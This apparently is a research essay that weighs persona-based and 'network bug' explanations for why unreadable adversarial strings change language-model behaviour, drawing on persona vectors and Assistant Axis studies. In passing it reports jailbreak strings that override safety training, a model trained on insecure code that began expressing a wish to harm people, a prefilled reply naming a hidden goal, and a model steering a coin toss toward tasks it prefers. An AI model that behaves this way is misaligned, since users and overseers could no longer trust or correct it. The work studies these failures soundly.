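Word fragments can also carry meaning that people miss. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022) studied an OpenAI image generator that was bad at drawing text. They asked it for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and the subtitles looked like gibberish. When they used these words as prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds.

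"Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2" suggested that the image generator associates certain gibberish words with particular things, but the words weren't very reliable. A phrase that seemed to mean "bugs" produced bugs or pests only about half the time. "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds more consistently, although in some art styles it produced flying insects. Many other gibberish words that appeared in DALL-E 2's images produced nothing consistent when used as prompts, and finding ones that worked took a lot of trial and error.

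*Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (Millière, 2022) offered a simpler explanation for the birds. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions and splits unfamiliar words into tokens. The phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" shares its first tokens with "Apodidae" and "Ploceidae", the Latin names of two bird families. CLIP probably learned to connect those tokens with birds from captions that contained the names.

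Millière showed that people can invent words on the same principle, but didn't test it on the original words. Combining parts of the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds gave "uccoisegeljaros", which made DALL-E 2 draw birds. The word parts didn't have to match CLIP's tokens, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation. Some invented words contained no meaningful parts and only resembled a type of word. "Woldenbüchel" produced German-looking villages, and many people would probably guess from the name that the place was in Germany.

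Some of these words, but not all, also worked on DALL-E mini, which had a different design, different training data and a different way of splitting words. "Farpapmaripterling" gave butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, while "maripofarterling", made from much the same parts, gave butterflies in both. The transfer probably comes from what both systems had learned about real words in several languages. Image classifiers that learned no words couldn't have this particular sensitivity.

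The Conversation pointed out in 2022 that word fragments might not explain everything. DALL-E 2 couldn't reject a prompt, so it had to produce a picture for any input, much as a classifier must assign a label to static. That explains why gibberish produces a picture, but not why the same gibberish repeatedly produces pictures of birds. Removing single letters from the made-up words also changed the pictures in specific ways, which neither the fragments nor the forced output predicts in detail. Researchers outside OpenAI couldn't inspect the model to check which fragments affected its output.

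## The assistant's character or the network beneath it

People often explain a chatbot's behaviour as they would a person's. If it agrees with everything, they call it eager to please. This is a psychological explanation, because it derives the behaviour from traits, beliefs and goals. Nobody explains GoogLeNet's labelling a panda as a gibbon that way, since GoogLeNet had no motive for the error. For an unreadable prompt, a psychological explanation would be that the string makes the language model portray a different character, which does something the usual one wouldn't.

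### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues named the "persona selection model", an idea they credit to many earlier writers. To predict text well, a base model has to keep track of who is speaking and what that person is like, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about the Assistant, making characters who would have given that reply more likely and the rest less likely.

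Much of the evidence comes from training that had strangely broad effects. When researchers trained a model to slip security holes into code, it also began expressing a desire to harm people. Training on old-fashioned bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. Neither result has much to do with the task, but both make sense if the model infers what kind of character would do it. When the training data included explicit requests for insecure code, the model didn't express a desire to harm people, since an obliging programmer would write such code on request.

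A prompt can also be evidence about the character. The theory is informal, but one way to write it down is

P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(reply | c, prompt)

where the sum runs over all the characters c that the model can portray. The first factor is how likely each character is to be the one speaking, and the second is how likely that character is to give the reply. (A real network need not store these numbers separately.)

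Suppose a model gives the Assistant a probability of 99% and a pirate 1%. The Assistant starts one in 10,000 replies with "Arr", and the pirate starts half of his that way. The chance of "Arr" is then about 0.5%. The prompt "You are a pirate" might raise the pirate's probability to 95%, and the chance of "Arr" to about 47.5%. If a garbled string also raised the chance of "Arr" to 47.5%, it might have made the pirate more likely, or it might have left the Assistant in place and disrupted what the Assistant writes. Only the first explanation is psychological, and we can't tell from the output alone which is right.

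### Moving the character with ordinary words

Readable text can change the character. For Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), researchers compared the internal activity of two small open models when their replies showed a trait, such as flattery, and when they didn't. The difference is a direction inside the network, called a persona vector. Adding the vector for flattery made a model flatter the user. When the team gave instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait, the vector's activity before the reply began predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait.

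Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped whole characters in three larger models. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, generated 1,200 replies per role, and averaged the internal activity over the replies that fitted the role. They then defined an axis:

a = (average activity as the Assistant) − (average activity in all other roles)

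Projecting a model's current activity onto this axis shows how close the model is to its usual character. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant's end made the models more likely to give themselves human names and life stories, and pushing harder often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Anthropic reports that emotional conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI also gradually moved the models away from the Assistant's end, while requests for help with code kept them near it.

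The team also tried 1,100 readable prompts that used a role to get harmful replies. Limiting how far the model's internal activity could move from the Assistant's end of the axis cut the rate of such replies by about half. The prompts that still worked might have acted through something other than this axis, or the limit might have been too loose to stop them. In ordinary conversations, the directions that distinguish characters accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in internal activity, so a string could affect a reply without affecting the character.

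A change of character is also less clean than the pirate example suggests. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish between the Assistant, a role it plays, and a character in a story it writes. In a small Gemma model, the roles kept a core of features associated with the Assistant and added others, whereas story characters lacked that core. Amplifying any of three features in an early layer could bring the Assistant back during a role-play, but only if the amplification covered at least part of a later user message. The model therefore seems to determine which character is speaking partly while it reads the user's message, where a garbled string would normally appear.

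### Strings that mean nothing

Strings found by search can make a language model do things its safety training taught it not to do, even when the strings mean nothing to people. Marks and colleagues list this among the evidence that seems to conflict with their theory. They doubt the simplest psychological explanation, which is that the model represents the Assistant as more likely to comply with a request because it contains such a string.

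They attribute the effect to "bugs" in the underlying network that corrupt its portrayal of the Assistant. They compare the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. Getting the author drunk can change how the character behaves, even though the author still means to write the same character. In the formula, the string affects the second factor but not the first.

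Marks and colleagues treat other strange errors the same way, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Suppose a character in a novel claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right temperature. The researchers think the sentence would count against their theory only if it had some purpose other than portraying the character, such as sending a coded message to readers.

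A reader of the post asked why the string should be thought to make the author drunk rather than persuade it. The string might work on the network as a statement that the Assistant should give in to a wish to please, even though people can't read it that way. If so, the psychological explanation would hold after all. Another reader, in the discussion under the post by Marks and colleagues, relayed an untested idea that such strings exploit overlaps between concepts that never occur together in the training text. This idea applies the superposition account of adversarial examples to text, and it would give the vague word "bug" a definite meaning.

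Some inputs seem to stop the model from portraying the Assistant at all. Marks and colleagues sent Claude Opus 4.5 a message that contained only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and it replied with many lines of Python code. Programmers use that notation for a blank to be filled in, so the model apparently continued the message as part of a program. Marks and colleagues also cite a finding that models asked to repeat one word many times eventually produce text like their training data. A garbled string full of brackets and symbols could have the same effect. Kervadec and colleagues found a link between garbled prompts and programming terms, which is weak evidence for this. In this explanation, the network is correctly predicting a different kind of document, so the character has not been persuaded and the portrayal has not broken down.

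### Can the theory be wrong?

If any effect that doesn't fit a character can be called a bug, evidence can support the theory but never count against it. A critic in the discussion made a similar complaint about the main evidence. The critic argued that if training on insecure code had left models harmless, supporters could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from careless but decent programmers. Marks replied that the code in the experiment didn't look careless. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples opened files to every user of a computer, though nobody had asked for that. The critic still disagreed about the code but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away, and asked for predictions made before the results were known.

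If a string works by disrupting the network, as the bug explanation holds, small changes to it should usually destroy the effect, whereas a persuasive message should survive rewording. Cherepanova and Zou's prompts are fragile, which fits a bug better. If it is a bug, the effect should also appear in models without an Assistant, and it shouldn't depend much on the Assistant's traits. If developers trained two assistants from the same base model, one cautious and one reckless, strings that made one produce a neutral sentence should often do the same to the other.

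If a meaningless string first made the network represent a different character, and the reply then followed from that character, this would count against Marks and colleagues' bug explanation but support their broader theory of personas. It would count against the theory if such strings regularly produced organised, goal-directed behaviour that fitted no character in the training text. Random errors wouldn't count against it, because a network can make mistakes while simulating a character.

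Even if the bug explanation is right, it limits what the theory can explain. Someone who knew everything about the Assistant's character still couldn't predict which strings would work, because that depends on the network. In the short version of their post, Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is and whether it will still hold as developers do more post-training. The critical essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls the theory an incomplete account of how AI behaves today.

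### Models without an Assistant

Base models offer the most direct test available. If garbled text affects a model only through the Assistant persona, it should have no effect before post-training creates that persona. Duan and colleagues gave two base models their garbled arithmetic problems, preceded by either one or eight solved problems in readable English to show what an answer should look like. The table also includes their results for chat versions of the two models, which saw no solved problems:

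| Model | Solved problems shown | Readable facts | Garbled facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 1 | 70% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 8 | 71% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B, chat | 0 | 85% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 1 | 74% | 33% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 8 | 87% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B, chat | 0 | 58% | 50% |

When given eight solved problems, the base models got about half as many garbled problems right as readable ones. The chat versions did only slightly better on garbled facts, so post-training doesn't seem to create the ability to use garbled text. The different set-ups make the exact gaps hard to interpret, however, and the study used only 100 problems, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance.

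The search for these strings used only chat models, which makes the strings' success on base models more informative. But the team didn't test base models on the original problems with their words shuffled. The chat versions solved about 20% of these shuffled problems, so some of the base models' success probably came from keywords alone.

Supporters of the persona theory could reply that a base model has characters too. Eight solved problems suggest a document by someone who is good at arithmetic, and the model could portray that person. There is good evidence that base models represent characters. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main directions in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, though they measured both on replies written by the post-trained version, which may have made the two look more alike. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides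 firmer evidence. It extracted persona vectors at several stages of pre-training, and these changed a model's behaviour 3 to 10 times as much as random directions or vectors made from shuffled labels. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that base models encode emotion as well as post-trained ones do, and presents this as support for the persona selection model.

So evidence from base models can't rule out every explanation based on characters, but it does count against one based on the Assistant. A character is also a poor explanation for how models read garbled arithmetic problems. Whichever character it portrays, even one good at arithmetic, the model has to get the number of starfish Carly collected from the garbled string. Rakotonirina and colleagues' prompts, which made base models write an exact continuation, also seem to depend on particular tokens.

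An effect that does depend on post-training looks quite different. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to toss a coin to choose between two tasks, one the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. In one example, 88% of its continuations gave the result that led to the preferred task, and 1% gave the other result. Across many versions of the text, its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability.

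Tests on base models can't settle the case that troubled Marks and colleagues, where a string overrides safety training, because base models have no safety training. The tests show that garbled text can carry information and make a model produce particular words before it is trained to be the Assistant, but someone could still argue that overriding the Assistant's training works differently.

### The first words and what follows

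The two explanations may apply to different parts of the same reply. A meaningless string might change the first few words by exploiting a weakness that many networks share. The model would then continue in the way that best fits a speaker who had begun like that, based on the characters it had learned. For instance, if a string made a reply start with "Arr", a model that had learned how pirates talk would probably continue in that style, even though the string had nothing to do with pirates.

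Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation. They describe the string as a fault in the network, but they use the persona theory to explain why the reply continues as it began. In another of their examples, they wrote the first few words of Claude Opus 4's reply themselves, about hiding a secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal of making paperclips, a cliché in stories about AI taking over the world. They think it very unlikely that post-training encouraged that goal, so it probably came from fictional AIs in the training text.

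This middle view would explain why the same weakness could affect systems differently. An image classifier gives only one label, so a changed label has no later output to affect. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so one changed word can affect the rest of the reply. But the view applies only to strings that work by changing how a reply starts. In the garbled arithmetic problems, the model had to recover facts from the string, and no first word would have supplied them.

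### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers already have the tools to test these explanations. They could collect unreadable strings that reliably produce a harmless result, such as a pirate-style reply, and readable prompts that produce the same result. Before the model writes anything, they would measure its position on the Assistant Axis and on the persona vectors for relevant traits. Measuring at the few tokens between the user's message and the reply is probably best, because Danilov and colleagues found many of their features there.

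The measurement needs a comparison with gibberish that doesn't change the reply. Melamed and colleagues found that garbled and readable prompts produce different internal activity, especially in the middle layers of assistants. Lu and colleagues mostly used a middle layer for their axis, so any odd string might move the model along it a little. Researchers could also use the random-direction and shuffled-label controls from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* to check that a shift is specific to characters.

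A shift before the reply still wouldn't prove that the character causes the reply, because the string could affect both separately. To test this, researchers could hold the model at its usual position on the axis and see whether the string still worked. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Before the reply | After the first few words | With the position held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
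| The string changes the character | Clear shift | Still shifted | The string mostly stops working |
| The string disrupts the portrayal | No more shift than with ineffective gibberish | Little further shift | The string still works |
| The string changes the first words, and the character follows | No more shift than with ineffective gibberish | Shift towards a character that fits those words | The first words still appear, but the rest returns to normal |

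Failing to find a shift would be weaker evidence than finding one, because the axis measures only one difference between characters and a string could change the character in some other way. The axis might also give a misleading reading for a model that had stopped portraying anyone and started writing code, since it compares the Assistant with other characters, not with computer programs. Repeating the experiment on a base model would show whether the same strings shift the characters a model can portray before it is trained to play the Assistant.

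Nobody appears to have published this experiment with unreadable strings. The tests by Anthropic and by Lu and colleagues used readable instructions and conversations, and Danilov and colleagues used emotional messages that anyone could understand. The closest study, *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (September 2026), examines how numbers in a prompt affect which animal a model says it prefers, even though the numbers have no obvious connection to the animals. The study ran pairs of number prompts, copied the internal activity from one into the other at five depths in the network, and let the model finish its answer. This can show which depths carry the numbers' influence, but the study didn't measure whether the model's character had changed.
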